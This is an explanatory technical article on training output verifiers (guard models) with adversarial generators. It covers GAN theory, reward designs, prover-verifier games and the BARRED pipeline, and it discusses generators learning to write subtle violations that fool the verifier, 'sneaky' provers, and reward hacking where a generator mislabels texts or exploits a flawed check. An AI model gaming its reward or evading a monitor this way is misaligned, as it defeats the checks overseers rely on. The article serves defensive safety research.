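# Using generative adversarial networks to produce non-compliant examples for training output verifiers

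## What output verifiers and generative adversarial networks are

An output verifier is a model that checks whether a language model's response complies with a policy, meaning the written rules that the response must satisfy. Its input is the response, usually together with the prompt. Companies use verifiers in customer-service assistants, medical chatbots and similar products, where they can block a non-compliant response before the user sees it. Papers also use the names guardrail, guard model, guardian model and safety classifier.

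A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained in competition. One produces artificial data, and the other learns to distinguish it from real data. GANs date from 2014, and their early successes were with images. Developers of verifiers have adapted this competitive training. A verifier needs examples of responses that break its policy, but these are scarce, so a second model (the generator) learns to write them while the verifier learns to catch them.

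### What a verifier reads and returns

Suppose a bank's assistant answers questions about its products, and the policy's only rule is that the assistant must not promise a return on an investment. A customer writes that she has £10,000, needs £13,000 for a house deposit, and is wondering about the bank's global share fund. The assistant might give any of these responses.

| Response | True label | Why |
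|---|---|---|
| "Put it in the global fund. You'll earn a guaranteed 8% a year." | Violating | An outright promise |
| "Markets go up and down. Leave the money in for five years, though, and you'll have your deposit." | Violating | No figure and no word like "guaranteed", but it promises her a gain of £3,000 |
| "The fund has averaged 8% a year over the past decade. I can't offer you a guaranteed return, though, and you could lose money." | Compliant | It reports the past and promises nothing |

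A filter that searched for the word "guaranteed" would catch the obvious violation in the first row, miss the subtle one in the second, and block the compliant near miss in the third. The second row also shows why a verifier usually takes the prompt as input. Without the customer's message, you couldn't tell that "you'll have your deposit" means a 30% profit.

Published systems differ in how they take in the policy. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that reads a list of rules along with a whole dialogue between user and assistant. It returns a fail if any rule is broken and a pass otherwise, with an explanation if the operator wants one. The motivating case is Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered to customers. A verifier with a fixed list of harms, such as violence and self-harm, has no category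 for refunds, so *DynaGuard* lets the operator write the rules and change them without retraining the verifier.

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, instead train a small verifier for each rule. One of their rules forbids a company's assistant to disclose the GPS coordinates of individual employees. They argue for small verifiers partly on speed and cost, since a verifier runs during every exchange with a user, and partly on accuracy, since they find that a small model trained on one rule can judge that rule more accurately than a much larger general model.

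Explanations also take time to produce. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that judges compliance with each policy on a list separately and writes out its reasoning only when it predicts a difficult case. An average example took 2.6 seconds with no reasoning and 11.6 seconds with reasoning on every policy, with nearly the same accuracy. AdaGuard checks user messages, not the assistant's replies, so it is closely related to an output verifier but not strictly one.

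Many verifiers produce a score first, and the operator chooses the threshold above which to block. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to read a three-sentence story excerpt plus one further sentence, and to score whether a character was injured in the further sentence. At a very low threshold of about 0.2%, their classifiers missed two or three of 2,447 injurious texts and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. That rejection rate is acceptable for a story generator, which can draw another sentence. It probably wouldn't be acceptable for a bank, because many customers with an ordinary question about a fund's history would have their answer blocked.

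### Why violating examples are scarce

A verifier learns from labelled examples of both compliant and non-compliant responses, but a working assistant mostly produces compliant ones. Ziegler and colleagues had contractors label 100,033 texts that had not been selected for injury, and 2.4% broke the rule. At that rate, a builder would have to label about 41,000 texts to find 1,000 violations. These texts were fan fiction, where characters come to harm fairly often. A bank's assistant already instructed not to promise returns will presumably break its rule much less often. If it did so once in 2,000 responses, the builder would have to label two million responses to find 1,000 violations.

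Existing datasets are less useful than their size suggests. Mazza and Levi found that only two of the 278 rules in the DynaGuard test set had at least 20 labelled dialogues with at least one violation among them. The violations in a dataset may also all be alike. For another task, checking whether an AI assistant's plan follows its instructions, Mazza and Levi used a benchmark with 112 plans that were supposed to represent failures. Every plan had the same fault, a missing tag at the end. A verifier trained on those plans could have scored perfectly by looking for the tag, so Mazza and Levi repaired the plans and had a person introduce other faults.

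The easy remedy is to ask a language model for violations, such as 500 responses in which a bank's assistant promises a return. Citing earlier research, Mazza and Levi warn that the output of such plain prompting clusters around typical responses. For the bank's rule, most would presumably be rewordings of the "guaranteed 8%" example in the first row. A verifier soon learns all it can from these. It needs more examples like the second row, and more like the third so that it doesn't treat every mention of a return as a promise. Mazza and Levi therefore ask their generator for cases close to the line between compliance and violation.

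People can write such cases, but slowly. Ziegler and colleagues paid contractors to find texts involving injury that the classifier would pass as safe. Finding one took 20 minutes on average against the first version of the classifier and 44 minutes against a version trained on earlier successes. A tool that suggested word substitutions cut these times to 13 and 26 minutes. The texts also changed in character. In a small sample, the worst text to get past the first classifier referred to the loss of a character's only hand. In the worst to get past the final version, a girl in the afterlife looks round and sees her father smiling at her, so the reader has to infer that he is dead.

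In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues also tried to fine-tune a language model to do the contractors' job, but didn't succeed. Language models write far better now, so that failure is weak evidence about whether the same attempt would work today. The attempt relied on the same idea as GANs, that one model can learn to produce examples that are difficult for another.

### The original generative adversarial network

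*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) trains two networks against each other. The generator, G, turns random noise z into a sample G(z), such as a picture of a handwritten digit. The discriminator, D, takes a sample x, which may come from the real data or from G, and outputs the probability D(x) that it is real. The paper compares G to a team of counterfeiters and D to the police, with each side forcing the other to improve until nobody can tell the forgeries from genuine notes.

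Both networks work on one quantity, V, which D tries to make large and G tries to make small:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is the average of log D(x) over real samples, and it is high when D gives real samples a high probability of being real. The second term is high when D gives generated samples a low probability of being real. G affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing samples that D gives a high probability of being real.

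Now hold G still and let D become as good as it can be. Write p_gen for the distribution of G's samples. At any particular x, the value of D(x) affects V only through

$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1 - D(x))$$

An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) has its peak where a/y = b/(1 − y), which is at y = a/(a + b). So the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

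If a kind of picture is three times as common in the real data as in G's output, D* gives it 0.75. If G produces a kind of picture that never appears in the real data, D* gives it 0. If G matches the data exactly, the two densities are equal at every x, so D* is 1/2 everywhere and even the best discriminator can do no better than chance.

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is also the best that G can achieve. Substituting D* into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. This divergence measures how far apart the distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. Their proof that training will reach that point assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum before each update of G, neither of which is true of real networks.

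In practice, "Generative Adversarial Nets" alternated one update of the discriminator D with one update of the generator G. Early in training, D rejects G's crude samples with such confidence that log(1 − D(G(z))), the term G minimises, is almost flat, and G gets very little gradient to learn from. The paper therefore proposed training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed point but a much steeper slope early in training. It also warned against training G for too long without updating D, because G may then turn many different noise inputs into the same output. The paper called this "the Helvetica scenario", but it is now usually called mode collapse.

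Developers usually train a GAN to get its generator, and if training succeeds, the discriminator ends up performing no better than chance. To build a verifier, they need to keep the model that judges outputs. The original discriminator, D, would make a poor verifier because it estimates where a sample came from, not whether the sample breaks a rule. A verifier trained on generated violations can also end up judging samples by their origin if it learns to detect artefacts, which are traces of how a text was produced.

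### Why text needed a different method

G learns from a gradient that passes back from D, through the sample, to G's parameters. This works well for images, because the gradient can call for one pixel to be slightly darker and another slightly lighter, and G's parameters can shift to match. Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so a token such as "guaranteed" can't be adjusted slightly. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that the vocabulary probably has no token that corresponds to the "slight change" D's gradient calls for. A tiny adjustment to G either leaves the chosen token the same or replaces it with a different one, so no useful gradient reaches G. For this reason, Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) rules out discrete outputs for a GAN generator that relies on standard backpropagation.

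Two early methods got around the problem. *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016) replaced the discrete choice of a token with a smooth approximation that a gradient can pass through. SeqGAN kept the discrete choice and, instead of passing a gradient through the text, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a numerical reward.

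SeqGAN treats writing as a series of decisions. At each step the generator has the tokens so far and picks the next one. When the sequence is complete, D scores it, and the reward is D's estimate of the probability that the sequence is real. A policy gradient method then adjusts the generator. ("Policy" is reinforcement learning's word for a model's way of choosing its actions, and has no connection with the written rules that a verifier enforces.) The update follows

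$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \simeq \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\, Q(Y_{1:t-1}, y_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log G_\theta(y_t \mid Y_{1:t-1}) \right]$$

Here J is the expected reward, θ is the generator's parameters, and Q is the value of choosing token y_t after the tokens Y_{1:t−1}. The formula uses the derivative of the generator's probability for each token, which is smooth, but not the derivative of D's score. Updates raise the probability of tokens with a high Q more strongly.

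Q takes some work to estimate because D can only score finished sequences. Yu and colleagues have the generator complete a partial text several times and average D's scores. To value the word "will" after "The fund", for example, SeqGAN would complete "The fund will" several times. If those completions score higher on average than completions of "The fund has", "will" becomes more probable and "has" less probable.

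The generator first learned to imitate real text, and the discriminator D learned to distinguish real text from the generator's. The two then trained in turns, with D receiving a new set of generated examples each time, equal in number to the real ones. Yu and colleagues reported better results than existing methods on poems, speeches and music. Their generators were recurrent networks, which today's large language models no longer use, so the numbers are only of historical interest. Training with a reward is still in use, and the reward can be any number that a program can compute for a finished text, including one that depends on whether a verifier misclassifies the text.

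Current systems mostly rely on newer training methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes outputs that scored better than expected more likely, and clips the objective so that changing the model a lot in a single update brings no extra benefit. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares each output with a group of others for the same prompt, which replaces the extra model that PPO uses to predict the expected score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), fits the model to preferences between outputs using a classification loss, without reinforcement learning. These methods can train verifiers as well as generators. DynaGuard and AdaGuard both used GRPO after a first round of training on labelled examples.

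## Choosing what each model is rewarded for

Training methods such as GRPO and DPO push a generator towards whatever scores well, so the score has to measure what the builder wants. A generator rewarded whenever the verifier gets its texts wrong might learn to write subtle violations, or it might learn to write compliant texts that are mislabelled as violations. Builders can choose from four main designs, and how each one treats the claimed label matters a great deal. The claimed label is the one ("violating" or "compliant") that the builder asked the generator's text to match.

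| Design | What the verifier learns to distinguish | What earns the generator a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Source discriminator | Real texts from generated ones | Texts that pass as real |
| Unchecked reward | Violating from compliant texts, trusting the claimed label | Texts for which the verifier finds the claimed label unlikely |
| Checked reward | Violating from compliant texts, using confirmed labels | The same, but only if a label check confirms the claimed label |
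| Extra class | Violating, compliant and generated texts | Texts that pass as real |

A label check is any test, independent of the two competing models, of whether the claimed label is correct. A person, a program or another language model could carry it out.

### Reusing the original discriminator

The simplest plan is to train an ordinary GAN and keep its discriminator, D, as the verifier. Suppose the bank has collected 200 real violations. It trains a generator to imitate them and rewards D for telling the real ones from the imitations. The generator's reward is log D(x) on its own texts. Nobody has to label the generator's output, because the bank already knows where each text came from.

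None of these rewards refers to the policy. Even the best possible D scores a text only by how often each source produces it. If the generator writes "You'll earn a guaranteed 8% a year" twice as often as the sentence occurs among the real violations, D gives it 1/3, even though it's an outright promise. Most of the bank's traffic consists of answers that occur in neither set, such as those about the fund's charges, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that D need not be defined for such texts. If training succeeds completely, D returns 1/2 for every text it has learned about, so no threshold can separate them.

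Using the assistant's ordinary responses as the real data instead doesn't help. D then learns to pass whatever resembles the assistant's writing, and the assistant writes the violations that the verifier has to catch.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, provide indirect evidence from Python bug fixing. Their discriminator read a problem, a buggy program and a proposed fix, and learned to tell human fixes from a model's. When the discriminator's score was the model's only reward, the model learned to make small edits, as people do, but it fixed no more bugs. Damani and colleagues reason that if correctness had been easy for the discriminator to learn, its score would have worked like a verifier's and accuracy would have risen. A promise in a bank's reply may be easier to detect than a bug, so the result might not fully apply here. Still, training rewards D for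 detecting promises only when they help it identify a reply's source.

### Rewarding the generator for the verifier's errors

A builder who wants a verifier of compliance can train it on compliance labels directly. The builder asks the generator for a text x with the claimed label y, and the verifier returns p(y | x), its probability for that label. The generator's reward is

$$r(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{p_G(x \mid y)}{p_0(x \mid y)}$$

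The first term is the verifier's loss on the claimed label. The verifier is trained to reduce this loss, and the generator is trained to increase it. In the second term, p_G is the generator's current probability of writing x, and p_0 is its probability before training. Averaged over the generator's output, this term becomes the KL penalty, which grows as the generator moves away from its starting version. β sets the size of the penalty.

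*DuoGuard* (Deng, Yang et al., 2025) uses this reward to train a multilingual classifier on generated user queries, each of which keeps the label of the real query that the generator rewrote. The reward takes little compute because it depends only on the verifier's output. It also gives the generator useful feedback early on, because a text that lowers the verifier's confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 receives a higher reward even though the verifier still classifies it correctly.

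Suppose the generator writes four texts for the bank's rule against promising a return and labels all four as violations. Without the KL penalty, the rewards are as follows.

| Text | True label | Verifier's probability of "violating" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You'll earn a guaranteed 8% a year." | Violating | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| "Leave the money in for five years, though, and you'll have your deposit." | Violating | 0.2 | 1.61 |
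| "I can't offer you a guaranteed return, and you could lose money." | Compliant | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| "Fund the will deposit your guaranteed five have." | Compliant (it promises nothing) | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The false claim in the third row gets the highest reward, nearly twice that of the subtle violation the builder wanted. The verifier judged this text correctly, but the generator receives 3.00 because the claimed label was wrong. If the verifier then trains on the text as a violation, it learns to block an answer the bank would be willing to send.

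The generator's incentive to mislabel compliant text grows as the verifier improves. Suppose further training raises the verifier's probability of a violation to 0.7 for the subtle violation and lowers it to 0.01 for the compliant text. The generator now earns only 0.36 for the subtle violation, but 4.61 for falsely claiming that the compliant text is a violation. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) found that their generator produced wrongly labelled texts when they rewarded it with the loss of a classifier that reads user prompts.

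The KL penalty removes gibberish more effectively than false claims. If β is 0.1 and training has made the gibberish a million times more likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(1,000,000), or 1.38, which lowers the gibberish's reward from 0.69 to −0.69. But the compliant answer is the kind of fluent English that the generator could always write. If training has made that answer ten times more likely, the penalty is only 0.23, and its reward is still 2.77.

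A short piece of algebra shows where the unchecked reward leads. Let the verifier train on equal numbers of real compliant responses and generated texts labelled "violating", and write D(x) for its probability that x is compliant. It then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{compliant}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{generated}}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

Without the KL penalty, the generator's reward is −log(1 − D(x)), so the generator minimises the second term of the verifier's objective. The two models then have the same objectives as in the original GAN, with compliant responses as the real data. The generator's best strategy is therefore to reproduce the bank's ordinary compliant responses and label them as violations. The verifier's best response to that strategy is to return 1/2 for them. The KL penalty is the only part of the reward that discourages this strategy.

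Deng and colleagues prove that their version of the game has an equilibrium and that training converges to it for a suitable β. Their proof assumes the inherited label is correct, so the result doesn't apply if the generator's rewriting has changed a text's true label. In practice they also filter the generated queries.

### Paying only for confirmed labels

The obvious repair is to run a label check before paying the generator:

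$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -\log p(y \mid x) & \text{if the check confirms } y \\ -c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with the KL penalty subtracted as before. Here c is a fixed penalty. If c is 1 and the check works, the obvious violation still earns 0.11 and the subtle one 1.61, while the false claim and the gibberish both get −1. The subtle violation now earns the most.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) gives two conditions that such a reward must meet. The verifier in the paper reads a whole solution to a grade-school maths problem and estimates whether the answer is correct. The generator, called a prover, should write solutions that the verifier accepts. These should be correct when the prover is assigned a "helpful" role and incorrect when it is assigned a "sneaky" one. A program checks correctness by comparing the final answer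 with the known one. Any solution whose correctness fits the assigned role must earn more than any solution whose correctness doesn't, however convincing the latter is. Among solutions that fit the role, a more convincing one must earn more.

The formula above meets both conditions for violations, since −log p is never negative and rises as the verifier becomes more confident that the text is compliant. Kirchner and colleagues found that, over successive training rounds, their verifiers became harder to fool and people working under time pressure became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions. So the generator was making subtler errors, and the check guaranteed that its answers were wrong.

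A bank would need to change the helpful role. Kirchner and colleagues wanted correct solutions that are easy to accept, mainly to make a model's reasoning easier to check. Someone building a verifier needs compliant texts that are hard to accept, like the answer that mentions a guaranteed return in order to refuse one. The same formula covers these texts if the claimed label is "compliant", since the reward is then high when the verifier wrongly leans towards "violating".

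The penalty c matters more when the check makes mistakes. If the check wrongly confirms one false claim in ten and there is no penalty, a false claim like the one in the example receives an average reward of 0.1 × 3.00 = 0.30, more than the obvious violation's 0.11. With a penalty of 1, its average falls to 0.30 − 0.90 = −0.60. This assumes that the check's mistakes are random. If the check reliably fails on one kind of text, the generator can learn to write that kind and receive 3.00 nearly every time.

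Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, use a penalty of 2 in a similar game, also on maths solutions. They give the sneaky model the correct answer so that it can avoid that answer without having to solve the problem. Their reward also gives −2 to a solution that is incorrect, as requested, but less convincing than the average of its group. A failed deception therefore receives the same penalty as a false claim, which is looser than the ordering that Kirchner and colleagues require. If the four texts above formed a group, this rule would give a positive reward only to the subtle violation. The sneaky model needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which Kim and Lee take as a sign that the verifier had become more robust.

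The source discriminator can be a useful supplement here. Damani and colleagues multiplied its score by the result of a correctness check, so an output that looked human earned nothing unless it also passed the check. In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed check, a model trained on the check alone learned to exploit the flaw. The combined reward raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with little exploitation of the flaw. For the bank, a similar factor might discourage odd texts that pass a faulty label check, though none of these studies tested it on a written policy.

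The drawback of the checked design is that the texts have to be checked. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but no program can decide whether "you'll have your deposit" is a promise. The checked reward is still the best of the four for training an output verifier, because the unchecked reward is highest for the texts that do the most damage.

### Adding a class for generated texts

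Another line of work grew out of image classification. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) added a class for the generator's outputs to the discriminator's ordinary classes. *GAN-BERT* (Croce, Castellucci and Basili, 2020) applied the method to text by adding it to BERT, a language model then a standard starting point for classifiers.

For a verifier, the classes would be "violating", "compliant" and "generated". Its loss has three parts:

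$$L_V = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}[\log p(y \mid x, \text{real})] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log(1 - p(\text{gen} \mid x))] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[\log p(\text{gen} \mid x)]$$

The first part trains the verifier to separate violating from compliant texts, using real examples with labels. The other two train it to separate real from generated texts, and for these a real example needs no label. The generator's loss is

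$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[\log(1 - p(\text{gen} \mid x))] + \left\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[f(x)] \right\rVert^2$$

where f(x) is the discriminator's internal representation of an example. The first term falls when generated examples pass as real, and the second falls when the average generated example resembles the average real one.

GAN-BERT's generator turns 100 random numbers into a vector of 768 numbers, the same format BERT uses to summarise a sentence. Because the generator outputs a vector instead of text, a gradient can pass straight back to it. After training, Croce and colleagues discard the generator and keep the classifier, which takes no more compute to run than BERT alone.

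This design makes unlabelled examples useful, and a bank has plenty of unlabelled responses. With about 85 labelled examples of five-way sentiment classification, GAN-BERT reached 30.4% accuracy, against 22.2% for BERT alone. By about 1,700 labelled examples, BERT alone had caught up. The design also has an advantage that Croce and colleagues weren't looking for. It never labels generated text "violating", so the verifier can't learn from that label to treat the generator's style as a sign of a violation.

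For the same reason, it gets no new violations. All four texts in the bank example would enter training labelled "generated", whatever their true labels, and the generator's reward wouldn't depend on the policy. The unlabelled responses wouldn't supply enough violations either, because if one in 2,000 breaks the rule, they are mostly examples of compliance.

Later variants came a little closer to what a builder needs. *Multitask Fine-Tuning and Generative Adversarial Learning for Improved Auxiliary Classification* (2024) gave the generator a target class label, but its output was still a vector. *READ* (2025) used a generator that writes text, partly because people can read its output when they debug the classifier.

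### Zero-sum and general-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one gains the other loses. The original GAN is zero-sum in the form that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed. In a general-sum game, the total can vary, and some changes benefit both players.

The unchecked reward is zero-sum apart from the KL penalty. The penalty applies only to the generator and doesn't depend on the verifier's actions, so it doesn't change the verifier's best strategy. The game is therefore strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one. *A game-theoretic approach for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) makes a similar point about GANs in which the generator has its own cost function.

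A penalty for false claims can change the game more than the KL penalty does. Suppose the builder corrects the label of each text that fails the check and also trains the verifier on it. The generator then gets a reward of −1 for the gibberish, and the verifier has a loss of 0.69 because it gives the true label, "compliant", a probability of only 0.5. If the generator writes the obvious violation instead, its reward rises to 0.11 and the verifier's loss falls to 0.11. Both do better, which can't happen in a zero-sum game. If the builder instead discards the failed texts, the verifier isn't trained on them, so the penalty acts like the KL penalty and the players' strategies are again those of a zero-sum game.

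Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, describe their game as general-sum for a similar reason. Their verifier judges single steps of mathematical reasoning, and it earns a reward for recognising a correct step even though the generator loses by writing one. They prove that an equilibrium exists, but add that it is between probability distributions over outputs. A network may be unable to represent those distributions, and they don't claim that training finds the equilibrium.

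A builder can't follow a general-sum game by watching a single number. The generator's average reward may rise because it fools the verifier more often, or only because it makes fewer false claims. Recording the share of texts that pass the label check separately from the share that fool the verifier helps show which has happened.

### Which designs are GANs

A general-sum design can still be a GAN. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* counts the version in which the generator maximises log D(G(z)) as a GAN, although it is no longer zero-sum. According to the tutorial, all the GAN games designed up to then trained the discriminator to separate real samples from generated ones, and differed only in the generator's cost.

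By that standard, the source discriminator is a GAN, and the extra-class design extends one, since part of its verifier's loss is still the original GAN task. The checked reward shares only the idea of training two models against each other. Its verifier predicts compliance, and its generator has no real data to match. Builders usually intend the unchecked reward to work like the checked one, but if the generator labels all its outputs as violations and the compliant examples are all real, the two models have the objectives of a GAN, and the generator learns to write compliant responses.

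## Writing the policy and collecting the first examples

Before training either model, the builder needs a policy precise enough to label examples with and a first set of examples that covers the ways an output can violate it.

### Turning a policy into a coverage table

Policies written for staff often put several requirements in one sentence. The builder should separate them, because a label on a compound rule doesn't show which part a response broke. *Inverting the Shield* (2026), a paper on generating safety tests from policies, splits "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" into two rules. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) stores each rule as a record with fixed fields, including whom it applies to, its conditions and exceptions, and the evidence that could test it.

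The bank's policy has only one rule, but it still leaves some cases unclear. A fixed-rate savings account does guarantee its interest, "You can't lose money" rules out a loss without mentioning a gain, and "Analysts expect 5%" is a forecast. If the policy doesn't cover these cases, two labellers may well label the same text differently. Suppose the bank decides that interest on savings accounts is an exception, that ruling out a loss counts as a promise, and that a forecast is fine if the response adds that it could be wrong.

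*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) usefully recommends including a rule in the policy document if removing it would leave a boundary case unresolved. Its harassment document, which a language model reads in full for every conversation it labels, is over 300 lines long.

Rules should also describe an effect rather than particular wording. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system that reviews organisations' documents, rewrites its rules for this reason. The bank's rule might become "do not lead the customer to believe that a gain is certain", which clearly covers "you'll have your deposit".

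The builder can then list the ways of breaking the rule.

| What varies | Values to cover |
|---|---|
| Topic | Share fund; pension; corporate bond |
| Explicitness | A stated figure; a gain implied by the customer's goal; an assurance that rules out a loss |
| Form of response | One-line answer; step-by-step plan; table of projected balances |
| Length of conversation | First reply; reply after the customer has pressed for certainty; promise spread over two replies |

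Four features with three values each give 81 combinations. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI on a classifier of user prompts, describes a much larger grid that crosses 2,940 narrow policy subcategories with the style of the request, the level of detail and the format. Because each example belongs to a known cell, the builders can count the examples in each cell and generate more where there are too few.

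With 1,000 examples and two labels, a full grid would give the bank only about six examples per cell. Covering the 12 values one at a time would give it about 42 for each value and label, but it might have no example of an implied gain in a table about pensions. As a compromise, the bank could include every pair of values at least once, which takes only nine well-chosen combinations here.

With a longer policy, the coverage table could miss some rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates policies into code that checks an AI agent's actions. It numbers the requirements and looks for any that have no rule in the code, as well as rules that match no requirement. The same check works for a coverage table.

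### BARRED, and how far prompting goes

Mazza and Levi's method, BARRED, prompts GPT-5-mini to write both the table and the examples, and uses the same model for all the checking. Its generator isn't trained and gets no information about the verifier's mistakes, so the results show how far a builder can get without adversarial training.

BARRED starts from a task description and a few unlabelled examples, between 10 and 30 in the published tests. GPT-5-mini proposes dimensions, which are features that could affect the verdict, and BARRED removes near-duplicates. The model then lists possible values for each dimension with their probabilities, because asking for a whole distribution produces less typical values than asking for one answer at a time. For the rule against disclosing employees' GPS coordinates, one value was the coordinates of a landmark rather than a person.

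To make an example, BARRED picks a dimension, one of its values and a label at random. The generator writes a case near the boundary, in the style of a seed example, and gives reasons for the label. An advocate and two judges, all played by the same model, then debate the label. The advocate always defends the claimed label. One judge has instructions to be lenient in finding that the criterion applies, and the other to be strict. If they don't both accept the claimed label, each reads the others' arguments and votes once more. BARRED keeps the example only if both judges accept the label. Otherwise it sends their objections to the generator, which tries again with the same label and dimension value.

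In one case, the generator was supposed to write a compliant dialogue about coordinates, but the assistant in it gave a customer the locations of three named technicians. Both judges rejected the compliant label. In the second attempt, the assistant declined to locate the technicians and gave the coordinates of two service centres instead, which is a good near miss.

Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 examples for each of four tasks and trained small models on them. Two tasks used customer-service dialogues: the GPS rule, and a rule that the assistant must send a set message once a user has repeated a request three times. The third task was to check whether an AI assistant's plan followed its instructions, and the fourth was to decide whether a text contained health advice. The table gives accuracy on the human-labelled test sets.

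| Model | Repetition (158 cases) | GPS (112) | Plans (164) | Health advice (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

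Training greatly improved both small models, but the paper overstates how consistently they beat much larger ones. The trained GPT-4.1-nano tied with GPT-5-mini on the GPS rule and led it by only a few test cases on repetition and plans. The trained Qwen model didn't beat the best prompted model on any of these four test sets. The bank would mostly gain GPT-5-mini's accuracy in a cheaper, faster model. Health advice is the exception. GPT-5-mini scored only 0.73 when asked directly, but a model trained on examples that GPT-5-mini had written and debated scored 0.89.

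Accuracy seems to depend heavily on the debate. When Mazza and Levi trained on unchecked examples, accuracy on human-labelled cases fell from 0.85 to 0.58. When a single model criticised and revised its own examples instead, accuracy was 0.53, little better than guessing on a balanced test. They suggest that a model working alone tends to reinforce its first judgement. In over 30% of 1,350 debates about plans, the judges disagreed at some point or agreed on a label other than the claimed one. Accuracy also rose as the generator drew on more dimension values, and the first few produced most of the gain.

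BARRED has less control over difficulty, because it doesn't measure whether its boundary cases are hard for the verifier. Mazza and Levi also built test sets with a similar process and had a person verify the labels. On the GPS and health tasks, every model they tested, including those never trained on BARRED's data, scored higher on these generated cases than on the human-labelled ones. Some of the gap may come from questionable labels in the human sets, but it suggests that asking for hard examples doesn't reliably produce them. An adversarial generator might do better, because its reward depends on the verifier's errors.

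### Compliant counterparts

If all the bank's violations are about investments and all its compliant examples are about lost cards and opening hours, a verifier can score perfectly by recognising the subject. It will then block every answer about investments. Each violation therefore needs a compliant example on the same subject that shares as much of its vocabulary as possible.

*HaloGuard 1.0* makes this a strict requirement. Its generator writes a harmful prompt together with a harmless twin, which keeps the topic but changes the purpose, for example by asking about the law or history of a dangerous subject. If any harmful subcategory has no twin, the software that builds the dataset reports an error. Harmless prompts near a boundary make up 48% of the 1.26 million examples, and harmful prompts make up 35%. The remaining 17% are ordinary requests, because a classifier can also raise false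 alarms on everyday text. So the bank should keep its answers about lost cards, but not rely on them alone.

*Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) describes an earlier way of making counterparts. Its classifier monitors a language model's response as the model writes it, using the model's internal representation of the text. The researchers wrote a "positive version" of each of 260 harmful prompts, changing a request for a plan to steal from a charity, for example, into a request for a plan to donate to one. They added 260 ordinary prompts and collected five responses to each of the 780, for a total of 3,900 prompt-response pairs. In a two-dimensional plot of the representations, responses to the positive versions generally lay between responses to the harmful and ordinary prompts, as the researchers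 had hoped.

Positive versions are easy to make, but they aren't very close to the boundary, so a classifier can learn that "steal" is bad and "donate" is good. For an output verifier, a closer counterpart keeps the prompt and changes only the response. The customer who needs £13,000 might read "Leave the money in for five years, and you'll have your deposit" in one example, and "Leave the money in for five years, and you may have your deposit, or less than you put in" in the other. Only the second is compliant, and because both responses have the same subject, the verifier can't use the subject to tell them apart.

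The bank can also make non-compliant examples by rewriting compliant responses, which it has plenty of. *PolicyGuard* tests its rules on non-compliant passages made this way, with the subject kept the same, and a person then verifies the label. If the generator writes or rewrites both examples in a pair, the verifier is also less able to infer the label from the generator's style.

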